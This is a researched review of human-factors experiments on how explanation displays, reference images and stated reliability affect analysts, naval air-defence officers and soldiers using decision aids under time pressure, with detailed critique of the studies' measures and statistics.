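# User studies of explanation aids in time-pressured military and intelligence analysis tasks

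## The tasks, the explanations and the measures

A decision aid is software that gives an operator advice, such as a name for a shape in a radar image, a threat rating for an aircraft or a recommended plan. An explanation aid is whatever the display adds to help the operator judge that advice, such as the evidence behind it, a reference picture or a stated level of confidence. Since the late 1980s, defence laboratories and universities have tested whether people who must decide quickly decide better when the advice comes with an explanation. The best-known program is Explainable AI, which DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, launched in the 2010s. Experiments outside that program began earlier and have continued since. The experiments vary greatly in fidelity, meaning how closely the task, people, equipment and stakes match real operations. The participants and settings range from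 experienced naval officers in a mock-up of a ship's combat centre to undergraduates at a desktop monitor.

### Three jobs

An imagery analyst may work with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected by a moving aircraft or satellite. SAR works at long range and in any weather, but it distorts sizes and distances and scatters bright dots over smooth surfaces. A tank in a SAR image therefore looks little like a tank, and analysts need training to read the images. Automatic target recognition (ATR), software that marks or names military objects in sensor images, is meant to make this easier. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2008), in *An Examination of SAR Image Interpretation Aids*, gave 25 analysts images that each held 10 to 18 vehicles, some marked with a red ring. Tanks and two kinds of armoured troop carrier counted as targets; trucks and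 bulldozers did not. One in five rings marked a truck or bulldozer, and one in five targets had no ring, so the analysts had to check every vehicle.

The experimenters drew those rings themselves, so the ATR is a simulated aid, meaning that experimenters script its advice instead of taking it from a working model. They also set its reliability at 80%, and that figure does not measure how well target recognition works today.

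An air-defence officer on a warship may have only minutes to identify an aircraft that turns towards the ship, flying lower than airliners usually do and some way outside the commercial air lane. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) lists 18 cues that experienced US Navy personnel use to make this decision. Six carried the most weight: where the aircraft came from, how its transponder answers an electronic challenge, intelligence reports, altitude, distance from an air lane, and the signature of its radar. The officers started from a guess, such as "airliner", and compared each reading with what an airliner would do. When a reading did not fit, they showed no sign of dropping the guess and instead interpreted the reading to fit it. They did this while tracking every other aircraft in the area, listening to voice messages and preparing reports, in a room that may hold more than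 20 consoles.

A soldier with a rifle may have only seconds to decide whether to shoot. Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, put 12 US military police on a live-fire range with pop-up targets. Each run had ten enemy and five friendly targets, which differed only in camouflage pattern. The shooters wore goggles that reduced the light, to about the level of dusk in the darkest condition. A simulated identification device on the rifle was right either every time or 60% of the time.

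Such a device gives minimal advice. Bryant and Smith (2011) simulated one for Defence R&D Canada in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*. It lit a blue lamp for a friend and otherwise stayed dark. Nothing on the rifle explains that a dark lamp in the field can mean an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder has failed, so the soldier has to know this already.

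### What counts as an explanation

In these three jobs, the ring, the threat rating and the lamp are advice. Everything else on the display that bears on whether to believe that advice is explanation, at least in a broad sense. The glossary of *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020), which has co-authors from British and American defence laboratories, defines explanation more narrowly, as information that "provides reasoning around why the system produced a specific output". Three of the kinds of explanation that experimenters have tested meet this narrower definition.

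The oldest type of explanation in air defence lists the sensor evidence for and against a threat assessment. The US Navy set up a program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and the program produced a display panel named Basis for Assessment. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the panel. It listed the data that supported the current assessment, the data that contradicted it, what was still unknown, and what the officer would have to assume to accept the assessment. To accept "threat", for instance, an officer might have to assume that the aircraft carries a weapon, and could send a friendly aircraft to check. The designers wanted the contradicting data to be easy to see because officers tend to hold on to their first guess.

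Rules and readable models show how a system reached its conclusion. Expert systems, the dominant form of AI in the 1980s, reached conclusions by chaining if-then rules that specialists had written, and could print the rules they had used. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes a recent descendant. Australian students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, and an aid called the Recommender proposed one. Bar charts showed the score it had given each vehicle for travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, with a symbol above the bar for each factor, such as rain, that it had taken into account. If it had not taken the rain into account, the symbol was missing, and a student who compared the chart with the map could catch the mistake.

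Researchers usually describe these displays by their transparency level, which is how much of an aid's reasoning, data and expected outcome the display reveals. Many use the three-level Situation-Awareness Agent-Based Transparency model. The lowest level shows the aid's goals, the next adds the reasons for its advice, and the highest adds what the aid expects to happen if the operator follows that advice.

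Written explanations are the newest kind of explanation aid, now that large language models can produce them for almost any output. They are also hard to check, since a paragraph can read well whether or not the advice is right. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions shown alone with similar predictions accompanied by generated text. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, and the difference was clearest among those who saw no text. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is more a reason for caution about generated explanations than an established finding.

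The remaining kinds are explanations only in the broad sense. Stated confidence gives the probability that the advice is right but no reason for the advice. In some conditions, the Recommender reported its confidence as "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and the students learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60%. Tatasciore and colleagues treat such labels as separate from transparency, which is sensible because a probability doesn't show how the aid works.

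Tomsett and colleagues show why an operator might want both an explanation and an uncertainty estimate. They imagine an analyst whose software has identified an enemy vehicle. The explanation shows that the software relied on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that this enemy paints the same patterns on all its vehicles, and so discounts the label. Then a second vehicle appears in a pattern that was absent from the training data. Here the explanation may be meaningless, because the software has never learned anything relevant, but a high uncertainty estimate would still give the analyst reason to doubt the label. They admit that the example is somewhat contrived, but it separates two ways the software can go wrong: reasoning badly from familiar data and meeting unfamiliar data.

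Reference images show what targets look like, which helps an analyst judge whether the software has marked a vehicle correctly but doesn't explain why the software marked it. In half the blocks of the 2008 SAR experiment, analysts could right-click on a vehicle to open a window with a photograph, a SAR image and sketches. If they clicked on a truck that the ATR had ringed by mistake, the window opened on one of the three target types, picked at random, and the analyst had to notice that the picture did not match.

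Disclosure of reliability is the least informative kind of explanation. The experimenter tells participants beforehand that the aid is right, say, 60% of the time. This may well change how willing they are to follow the aid, but it cannot help them identify which of its answers are wrong.

### Why the clock matters

In these jobs, reading an explanation takes time away from other work. The students with the Recommender had at most 25 seconds for each mission, and a late answer counted as wrong. In practice trials without the aid, they needed about 14 seconds on average to work out the answer. A student who also worked out the answer to check the Recommender's advice would therefore have about 11 seconds left to study the charts.

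People who are short of time may simply accept advice without checking it, and not necessarily out of laziness. According to the theories of monitoring that Tatasciore and colleagues draw on, people look where they expect looking to be useful, and checking an aid that is usually right usually changes nothing. Reliance on AI advice rose under time pressure in two 2026 experiments outside defence, *Stuck on Suggestions* (on pathology) and *Offloading Score*. The worry for explanation aids is that a hurried operator will see that reasons are given and feel reassured without reading them.

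A good display can, however, save time by doing part of the checking for the operator. The students made their correct decisions faster with the fuller charts than with the sparser display. Each experiment should therefore measure how much time reading adds rather than assume that it slows the operator.

### The measures

Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right, whatever the aid advised. Decision time runs from the moment the information appears to the response, but the details vary. Tatasciore and colleagues averaged the times for correct decisions only. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, the text appeared word by word and the clock started once it was complete, so the recorded times exclude any reading done while the text was appearing, although those seconds would count for an officer with an aircraft closing on the ship.

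Workload is the mental effort a task demands. Experimenters usually ask people to rate their own workload, often on NASA-TLX, a questionnaire with six scales that include mental demand, time pressure and frustration. The students with the Recommender had five seconds after every mission to give a single rating from 1 to 10.

Trust is a person's stated confidence in the aid, measured by questionnaire. Reliance is how often the person follows the aid's advice, measured from behaviour. Overreliance means following the aid when it is wrong. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, the standard review since 2004, argues that trust guides reliance, especially when the automation is too complex to understand fully. But trust does not fully determine reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that people may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with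 them, and that others may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. A trust score also averages over all of a person's earlier experience with the aid. The students filled in their trust questionnaire after each block of 100 missions, so their scores cannot show whether they followed the Recommender on the right missions.

That last property is trust calibration: how well trust or reliance tracks whether the aid is right. A well-calibrated operator accepts good advice and rejects bad advice. To measure it from behaviour, researchers borrow two statistics from signal detection theory, which began as a way to describe how radar operators and other observers pick signals out of noise. Let H be the share of correct advice that people accept and F the share of wrong advice that they accept. Then

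d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% gives 0 and 84% gives about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice. It is zero when they accept both at the same rate, whatever that rate is. Response bias, c, measures their general tendency to accept advice, and a negative value means that they lean towards accepting it. Because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%, researchers adjust these scores slightly inwards. Someone who accepted none of 25 wrong recommendations would be counted as having accepted half of one, which gives an F of 2%.

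Comparing these numbers across studies requires caution. In the rifle experiments, a "hit" is shooting an enemy and a "false alarm" is shooting a friend, so d′ measures how well people tell enemies from friends, with or without an aid. Bryant and Smith also treat a tendency to shoot as a positive bias, which reverses the sign used here.

### An invented example

In an invented example, an aid gives advice on 100 trials and is right on 80 of them. Each trial has only two possible answers, so rejecting wrong advice always yields the right one. Without explanations, people accept 90% of the correct advice and 60% of the wrong advice. With explanations, they accept 95% and 75%.

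| Invented example, 100 trials | Advice alone | Advice plus explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 12 | 15 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 8 | 5 |
| Right decisions | 80 | 81 |
| Advice followed, right or wrong | 84 | 91 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Response bias, c | −0.77 | −1.16 |

These people accept four more pieces of good advice and three more pieces of bad advice, so their accuracy rises from 80 to 81. They have become no better at spotting bad advice. Their d′ has slipped, by an amount that a small experiment could not distinguish from no change, and c has moved a long way towards agreement. An experimenter who measured only accuracy could report a small success, and trust ratings would probably rise too if people liked the explanations. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what the bad advice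 was, since three more trucks on a target list might be tolerable but three more friendly soldiers under fire would not be.

The gain also depends on how often the aid is right. Explanations raise accuracy by 5 percentage points on trials where the aid is right and lower it by 15 points where it is wrong. If the aid is right on a share p of trials, the net change is 0.05p − 0.15(1 − p), which is zero when p is 75%. Below that, explanations reduce accuracy. For example, with an aid that is right on 60% of trials, accuracy falls from 70% to 67%. The Recommender was right 75% of the time and the simulated ATR 80%, so the reliability an experimenter chooses can affect whether an explanation seems to work.

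The calculation holds only if people go on accepting advice at the same rates when the aid gets worse, and real analysts may not. In *The effects of the reliability of an automatic target recognition system*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) varied the system's reliability for 12 expert readers of SAR images. With a more reliable system, the analysts found more of the targets but also raised more false alarms. They had become more willing to call something a target, which would have looked like purely an improvement if only the targets found had been counted. A study therefore needs to report both d′ and c, or at least the two acceptance rates used to calculate them.

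### Compared with what?

In the same invented example, people with no aid might get 70 of the 100 trials right. An experiment that compared them with people who had both advice and explanations would find a gain of 11 points, but 10 of those points would come from the advice. To measure what an explanation contributes, an experiment must give the comparison group the same advice, with the same errors, and leave out only the explanation.

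A second benchmark is the aid's own score. In the example, someone who accepted every recommendation would score 80, the same as the people who weighed the advice alone.

Many military studies tested whole aids rather than the explanations within them. Bryant and Smith compared soldiers' aids with no aid, which is the right test for an army deciding whether to buy one but doesn't measure the effect of explanation. Morrison and colleagues compared eight naval teams using their usual displays with and without a new display added. The new display had seven panels, including the Basis for Assessment, which listed evidence. The researchers lacked the resources to test the panels separately, so it is unknown how much of any improvement came from the list of evidence.

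The 2008 SAR experiment comes much closer to a fair test. The red rings appeared in every block, while the information window appeared in only some. Tatasciore and colleagues likewise kept the Recommender's advice in every condition, and each student used both displays, half of them starting with the fuller one. But even the sparser display showed how heavily the Recommender weighted speed, fuel and discovery. Their experiment therefore compares more explanation with less, and a null result could simply mean that the smaller amount had already provided the benefit.

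## Image-reading trials with analysts and students

Explanations have helped less in image-reading trials than the task would suggest. A window of reference pictures made no difference to expert analysts' accuracy, and a striking gain reported in 2023 came from a display that could hardly have explained anything. Explanations should suit image reading because the analyst has the picture on screen, and help in comparing it with the aid's output about a particular spot should expose at least some of the aid's errors.

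### A window of reference pictures

In half the blocks of the 2008 experiment by Setter and colleagues at the University of Haifa, analysts could open a window of reference pictures. The researchers also compared a magnifier that followed the mouse over the image, enlarging a square of it, with one that showed the enlargement at the side of the screen. Each analyst read 18 images under each of the four combinations.

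The analysts set their own pace, and the computer recorded the average time they spent per vehicle. They gained a point for each target they marked and lost one for each wrong mark. They received no feedback until the end, when they saw their total score and compared it with their colleagues' scores. Five of the 25 analysts did so badly that the researchers judged their knowledge of SAR targets to be superficial and excluded them, so the results below are for the other 20.

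| Display | Targets marked | Trucks and bulldozers marked | Seconds per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving magnifier, with window | 78% | 27% | 3.70 |
| Side magnifier, with window | 80% | 26% | 4.60 |
| Moving magnifier, no window | 79% | 27% | 4.00 |
| Side magnifier, no window | 79% | 26% | 4.70 |

The window made no difference to accuracy. Averaged over the two magnifiers, analysts found 79% of the targets both with and without it, and they mistakenly marked trucks or bulldozers just as often. Each analyst judged nearly a thousand vehicles, half of them with the window available, so a large benefit is unlikely to have been missed for lack of data.

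The researchers also conclude that the window slowed the analysts down, but this conflicts with their own table. Their text gives 4.65 seconds per vehicle with the window and 3.85 without it, while the table gives averages of 4.15 seconds with the window and 4.35 without. In the table, 4.65 and 3.85 are the averages for the side magnifier and the moving magnifier, so someone seems to have swapped the labels. If so, it was the side magnifier that slowed the analysts, though the difference was not statistically significant, and the window did not visibly slow them.

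The analysts' 79% was slightly below the 80% they would have found by marking every ringed vehicle and no others, since the simulated ATR ringed 80% of the targets. The researchers checked whether the analysts had simply copied the rings and found that they had not. The analysts marked 84% of the ringed targets but only about 40% of the ringed trucks and bulldozers. An overall rate of 79% implies that they also found about 59% of the targets without rings. They found some targets that the ATR had missed, but lost about as many by rejecting targets it had ringed correctly.

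The 40% measures overreliance, which the window should have helped with most, since clicking on a ringed bulldozer brought up a picture of something else. The researchers report the 40% only for all blocks combined, so the window could have led to some improvement on these vehicles. That improvement would barely have changed the overall false-alarm rate, because most trucks and bulldozers had no ring.

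A simpler explanation for the lack of benefit is that the analysts seldom looked at the window. In a questionnaire afterwards, 11 said they had used it only when unsure about a vehicle, six only for ringed vehicles, and three for every vehicle. The researchers also tracked the eyes of nine of the analysts during a short version of the task with eight images, four before the main experiment and five after it. Those tested before looked at the parts of the window for 6.1 seconds on average, and those tested after, who had already spent about two hours on the task, looked for 0.4 seconds.

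This pattern suggests that people used the window to learn what the five vehicles looked like and stopped consulting it once they knew. Even the newcomers had just practiced with large photographs and SAR views of the same vehicles, so they had little left to learn from the window. Less experienced readers, or analysts looking at an unfamiliar army's vehicles, might gain more from it.

The window's contents may also have been at fault. The analysts looked mainly at the ordinary photograph and almost never at the sketches, although the photograph least resembled what they had to interpret. The window had only one SAR view of each vehicle, and a vehicle's radar image changes with the angle. Analysts asked for views from several angles, the vehicles' dimensions, and information on how such vehicles are usually deployed. The researchers proposed replacing the window with a searchable database.

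The eye-tracking revealed a possible drawback of the window. The nine analysts never looked at 52 of the vehicles, about 6% of the total, and they skipped more when the window was present. The researchers suspect that glancing to the side made people lose their place. Analysts were no less likely to skip ringed vehicles. But when they did look at a vehicle, they looked longer if it was ringed, spending 3.3 seconds on a ringed truck or bulldozer and 2.7 seconds on a target without a ring. The ATR therefore influenced where they spent their time as well as what they decided.

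### Broader aids for image analysts

At Wright State University in Ohio, the human-factors researcher Mary Fendley designed an aid that addresses two of these problems. It included an "image bank" with several views of each target and a marking procedure to stop analysts from overlooking items. A message board listed recent sightings in the area. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, which had published the Haifa study, supported the project.

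Zelnio and Fendley (2018), in *Human performance modelling for image analyst decision support design*, tested a decision aid on both optical and synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. People who used it were more accurate and more confident, but they took longer. They trusted the aid more on optical images, although their aided answers were more accurate on SAR images. They may have trusted it more on optical images because it is easier to check whether the aid is right on those images.

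That comparison is between people who had the whole aid and people who had no aid, so the advice alone could have raised both accuracy and confidence.

### Six models and a table of statistics

Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don't Know*, tested a very different explanation on analysts with a background in geospatial intelligence, the study of imagery and maps. Hood, a research fellow at National Intelligence University, a US government institution, recruited 75 analysts. The 47 who finished had about eight years of imagery experience on average. They were asked to count the four-door sedans in four blurry satellite images that also contained hatchbacks and two-door cars. Two geospatial analysts had established the right answers beforehand, agreeing on 92% of the cars and settling the rest by discussion. Hood recorded how long participants took but set no time limit.

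The simulated aid supposedly ran six models on each image. In the simple format, it showed only the recommended estimate. In the detailed format, it showed a table with a column for each model and more than a dozen rows of statistics. Participants learned to use two of these rows, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which are scores that statisticians use to choose between models. They looked for the column with the lowest scores and read off that model's estimate. For the sample image, the six estimates were 7, 4, 26, 8, 6 and 24. The second model had the lowest scores, so the advice was 4.

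The group with the detailed format had a mean counting error of 3.94, against 6.06 for the group with the simple format. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.03), with a Cohen's d of about 0.7, which is a respectable but ordinary effect. Hood reports a d of 3.35, which would mean that the groups barely overlapped, but that calculation uses standard errors instead of standard deviations.

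It is hard to see how the explanation could have caused this result. Explanations are supposed to help people tell good advice from bad. Hood drew each recommendation at random from a range centred on the true count, so the advice was right on average but any single number could be far off. The statistics were also artificial, and a low score indicated which estimate to read but not whether it was close to the true count.

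The detailed format also did not make people follow the advice more closely. Hood measured reliance as the distance between a person's count and the recommendation, which averaged 5.0 with the detailed format and 6.0 with the simple one. The difference was not significant (p = 0.26). These results are also evidence against the suspicion that the simple format did harm by fixing a random number in people's minds. If it had, the simple-format group should have stayed closer to the advice than the detailed-format group, but if anything it was further away.

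The table gave five more estimates than the single number did. If these also scattered around the true count, people who roughly averaged all six would usually have come closer than people who saw one random number. The spread from 4 to 26 also showed, roughly and unintentionally, how uncertain the aid's estimates were, which may have helped by sending people back to the image to count more carefully.

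Dropout is another possible cause. Twelve of the 37 people with the simple format quit, as did 16 of the 38 with the detailed one. Hood correctly notes that these rates do not differ significantly, but different kinds of people may still have left each group. If the detailed statistics drove away the less patient analysts, the 22 who remained would have counted better with any display. Random assignment does not rule this out, because Hood's result compares only the 47 people who finished, not all 75 who started.

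Hood's experiment lacked two groups that would have settled much of this. A group given the six estimates without the statistics would have shown whether the estimates alone were enough, and a group that counted without advice would have shown whether either format was better than no advice.

The monograph is also unreliable about how participants felt about the aid. Hood writes in the summary that participants reported relying more on the aid when its advice was more explainable, but the results show the opposite. On a seven-point scale, people with the detailed format rated their own reliance at 3.35, and those with the simple format at 3.72 (p = 0.06). The same pattern was stronger in Hood's second experiment. Hood also writes in the list of findings that detail reduced dislike of the aid, but writes in the discussion that detail increased it, so neither claim is reliable.

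### Letting people choose the format

Hood's second experiment tested whether people do better if they can decide how much explanation they get. The participants were 124 current and former business analysts and editors from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and they counted errors in written passages instead of cars in images. All of them learned about both formats. Half could choose a format, and Hood assigned the other half to one at random. About two-thirds of those who could choose took the simple format.

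| Format | Mean error, format assigned | Mean error, format chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 4.83 (14 people) | 3.35 (38 people) |
| Detailed | 3.04 (14 people) | 3.46 (17 people) |

These error figures come from Hood's appendix, because the main text repeats the reliance ratings where the errors should be. Only the people Hood assigned to the simple format did clearly worse than the others. Those who chose that format themselves did about as well as those with the detailed one. Hood concludes that being allowed to choose may matter more than the explanation, and suggests that choosing made people work harder, although they spent no more time on the task.

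This idea is attractive because offering a choice of format takes almost no effort, but the evidence for it is thin. Among people who had a choice, 89% finished, compared with only 45% of those without one. Hood reads this as a sign that choice keeps people engaged, and a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. But the dropouts left just 14 people in each of the assigned groups, all of whom carried on when most of their group gave up. One might expect such people to be unusually conscientious, which makes the poor counts of those with the simple format harder to understand.

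In the second experiment, which used a text task, the detailed format was again associated with fewer errors among participants given no choice. This repeats the main result of the first experiment, so the effect may well be real. Its cause is still unknown, and both experiments have the same weaknesses: an invented table, no group without advice, and heavy dropout.

### Telling analysts how reliable the aid is

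A much simpler explanation is a single figure for how often the aid is right. In their 2007 experiment, Setter and colleagues correctly told 12 Israeli Air Force analysts before each block whether the ATR's marks would be 80%, 50% or 33% reliable. Each block had a matching block without marks, made from mirror images of the same pictures, so that the researchers could subtract the effect of image difficulty.

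| Reliability | Targets marked, without → with ATR | Distractors marked, without → with ATR | Response bias c, without → with ATR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% → 71% | 18% → 27% | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| 50% | 69% → 69% | 24% → 23% | 0.11 → 0.12 |
| 33% | 66% → 52% | 26% → 21% | 0.12 → 0.38 |

The last column is calculated from the mean rates in the other two. A higher c means that analysts were more reluctant to call any vehicle a target. They were more reluctant with the least reliable ATR than with no ATR. Their sensitivity, d′, did not vary with the ATR's reliability in this way, so a better ATR did not make them better at telling a tank from a truck.

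The top row calls for caution because analysts using the ATR found nearly the same share of targets at 80% reliability as at 50%. The difference between the two blocks comes mostly from the unmarked twins, where analysts happened to do worse on the images paired with the 80% ATR. The drop at 33% is more convincing. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from telling analysts the ATR's reliability, because the announced figure and the real performance always changed together. At 33%, an analyst could have noticed that two marks in three were wrong without being told.

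Setter and colleagues saw a way to use this tendency. If the ATR gave a separate confidence figure for each vehicle, analysts would accept high-confidence marks more readily and low-confidence marks less readily. In an invented example, an ATR marks 100 vehicles, of which 80 are targets. It assigns high confidence to 50 marks, including 48 targets, and lower confidence to the other 50, including 32 targets. An analyst who cannot read the images and accepts 75 marks at random will accept, on average, 60 targets and 15 distractors. If the same analyst instead accepts every high-confidence mark and a random half of the others, the 75 accepted marks will include, on average, 64 targets and 11 distractors, a gain in sensitivity that doesn't require examining any vehicle more closely.

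This works only if the confidence figures are accurate. The simulated ATR of 2007 did not provide any, but Harris, Capiola and colleagues note in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* that more recent research has produced machine-learning models that convey their confidence accurately.

Spain (2009) asked 115 participants to look for hidden enemy targets in simulated SAR images with the help of an aid. The aid claimed to be 75%, 50% or 25% confident, and Spain presented it as either an expert or a novice. Both the stated confidence and the supposed expertise affected how much participants trusted and complied with the aid. The label "expert" gives even less information than a percentage about whether the aid is right on a particular image.

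Changing how an aid expresses its confidence may also affect whether people accept its advice. In a separate experiment, Hood had 157 online workers play film executives and choose which films to produce based on their posters. The aid expressed its confidence either in words, such as "likely", or as a 75% probability, and for some people the format switched between the practice round and the real one. Participants whom Hood had led to see themselves as non-experts accepted about 4.5 recommendations after a switch and 3.9 without one, even though the switch added no information about the films. Those who saw themselves as experts showed no reliable change.

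## Simulator experiments with air-defence crews and fighter pilots

Unlike the analysts in the image-reading trials, who studied still pictures at their own pace, naval officers and fighter pilots have to judge moving aircraft from readings that change by the minute. Since the 1990s, American, British and Swedish researchers have tested them at simulated consoles and in simulated cockpits, with displays that explain a threat or the advice of an aid. Several of the displays improved performance, but much of the benefit seems to have come from plain data that people would otherwise have had to remember or ask for. The experiments rarely separate this benefit from that of the explanations.

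### Recognising a threat or building a story about it

The designers of the US Navy's TADMUS display took their idea of explanation from research on juries. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie had found that jurors organise the evidence into a story about what people did and why, and that the story they settle on determines their verdict. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) applies this account, known as explanation-based reasoning, to officers in a warship's combat centre.

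Four principles determine which story people accept and how firmly they believe it. A good story accounts for most of the evidence (coverage) and does not contradict itself (coherence). People are more confident in a story if they can't think of a rival (uniqueness), and they choose the verdict or action that best matches the story (goodness of fit).

Air-defence officers can easily build more than one story to explain an aircraft's behaviour. If an aircraft heads for the ship and ignores radio warnings, the pilot may be attacking, only trying to harass the ship, or flying without equipment that can receive the warnings. Officers generally regard aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and those below 10,000 feet as more of a threat, but many fly in between. A pilot who slows down at low altitude could be trying to get better targeting information or could have an ordinary reason.

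Officers seldom reason this way, however. More often they recognise a contact as similar to one they have met before, which brings a familiar response to mind. The researchers call this feature matching. Analysts who studied 14 real incidents on Aegis cruisers, which are air-defence warships, identified 183 decisions by commanders, 103 of them about what was going on. According to Hutchins and colleagues, the commanders reached about 87% of these 103 by feature matching and 13% by building a story, or roughly one story per incident.

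A story-building aid can therefore affect only a small share of decisions. Those decisions may well be the important ones, since people turn to stories when the facts seem to conflict. But averaging performance over a whole scenario will make the effect hard to detect in an experiment.

The Navy researchers had also studied what went wrong with existing displays by testing six pairs of officers. Each pair consisted of a ship's commanding officer and its tactical action officer, who directs the ship's response to threats. They worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, each with 11 to 14 contacts of interest and many others in the background. Morrison and colleagues report that officers in this baseline testing confused track 7003 with track 7033, or remembered an aircraft as climbing when it was descending. Some kept their first threat assessment for the whole scenario, whatever new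 information came in.

Most of the new display helped crews with forgetting, such as forgetting an aircraft's altitude. One panel drew each aircraft's past altitude and range as a line, so that a descent was visible at a glance. Another showed which responses were due and which the team had already made. The main remedy for a different problem, clinging to a first impression, was the Basis for Assessment panel, which listed evidence for and against a threat.

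### How the display set out the evidence

Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, distinguish command displays, which give an instruction such as "engage" without reasons, from status displays, which describe the situation and leave the decision to the officer. The designers preferred status displays because an officer who received a bare instruction to fire would first have to infer the reasons for it. Officers who reviewed early versions also wanted to see the raw data before deciding to engage.

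The system still gave advice. One panel labelled the selected contact a threat or a non-threat, and another ranked the contacts by priority. An officer who doubted a ranking could check the Basis for Assessment to see why the system had ranked that contact so high.

The Basis for Assessment used a fixed set of possible conclusions and treated each piece of data as evidence for one of them. For a given conclusion, it listed the assumptions that would explain away any data supporting a different one.

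In an invented example, an aircraft is descending towards the ship inside a commercial air lane and not answering the radio. If the officer considers "threat", the descent and the silence are supporting evidence, and the officer has to assume that the pilot is using the air lane as cover. If the officer considers "non-threat", the air lane is the supporting evidence, and the officer has to assume that the radio is faulty and the descent has an innocent cause. The data are the same in both cases, but the panel lets the officer compare the assumptions directly, and one set may be much harder to believe than the other.

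A weakness of this scheme is that it ties each reading to one conclusion, while the same researchers stress in their companion paper that many readings fit several. An altitude of 15,000 feet is a poor clue either way, but the software may still list it as evidence, and the officer would not know how arbitrary that entry was.

### Eight teams with and without the display

Morrison and colleagues tested the system with eight expert teams in a San Diego laboratory that simulated a ship's combat centre, focusing on each team's commanding officer and tactical action officer. After training on both systems and running two practice scenarios, each team ran two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the new display added, in an order that varied between teams, for 32 runs in all. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions near a coast, where teams had to deal with a large number of contacts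 in a short time, many with unclear intentions.

| Measure | Result with the new display |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified, early and midway | More (p < 0.05) |
| Critical contacts identified, late | About the same |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | More (p < 0.05) |
| Contacts warned or illuminated with radar | No difference |
| Messages exchanging sensor data | Fewer per minute (p < 0.05) |
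| Share of messages about critical contacts | Slightly higher, not significant |

The experimenters measured the officers' grasp of the situation by stopping at set moments to ask which contacts were of greatest interest, then comparing the answers with those of five independent experts. Officers did better with the new display early in the scenario, but the advantage had disappeared by the end, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious by then. An early advantage is still valuable because it leaves more time to respond.

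The result on warnings and radar is harder to interpret. Illuminating an aircraft means pointing a radar at it, which its pilot may take as a provocation. The researchers had predicted that officers with a better picture of the situation would take provocative steps later. They found no difference in how many contacts the teams warned or illuminated. Several of their experts then argued that these actions were a poor measure, because a commander who understood the situation might rightly hold back. That is plausible, but if good judgement can lead to more warnings, fewer warnings or the same number, the measure is not evidence for or against the display.

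Morrison and colleagues also say the display increased confidence and reduced workload, but they report no measurement of either. The drop in messages is consistent with lower workload, though officers could also have talked less because they were busy reading.

The researchers did not test the panels separately, but most of the indirect evidence suggests that the Basis for Assessment contributed little to the measured gains. Once a minute, observers noted where the officers were looking. The officers were attending to the new display in 66% of these samples, mostly to its upper half, which held the panels for tracking a single aircraft and planning responses. The Basis for Assessment was in the lower half.

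The teams' conversations support the same conclusion. About a fifth of all messages were requests for clarification or replies to them. With the new display, a smaller share of these clarifications concerned speed and altitude, electronic signals, or which aircraft was which. Clarifications about where a contact was on the map or how it had responded to a warning did not change, and the display gave little or no help with either. The benefit therefore appeared only where the display supplied a fact. This is good evidence that the officers used the display, but it is mainly evidence that having facts at hand helps.

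The officers said that the Basis for Assessment panel helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to use it, which is an important condition because they have little time in this work. They also rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft. Morrison and colleagues write that the panel reduces the likelihood of such attacks, but their evidence is these ratings, and they report no count of mistaken attacks with and without the panel. Officers found panels that were mainly text harder to use than those they could take in at a glance.

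The Comparison to Norms panel used coloured squares to show how well an aircraft's readings fitted the template of a known threat. Officers disliked it and did not use it as the designers had intended, even though it supported feature matching, the strategy they use most. Experienced officers may not need software to recognise a familiar pattern. They may have used the panel as a reference instead. When an officer moved the cursor over the entry for electronic signals, the panel displayed the name of the radar, the type of aircraft that carries it and the missile to expect, which saved a call to the electronic-warfare operator. The designers dropped the panel from the next version.

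The evidence that messages about sensor data became less frequent is also weaker than it looks, though the finding may be right. The test gave t = 2.16 with 15 degrees of freedom, just past the threshold of 2.13. Fifteen degrees of freedom imply 16 pairs of observations, but there were only eight teams, so each team was apparently counted twice, and two results from the same team are not independent. With eight independent pairs the threshold would be 2.36, although averaging the results by team would also change t.

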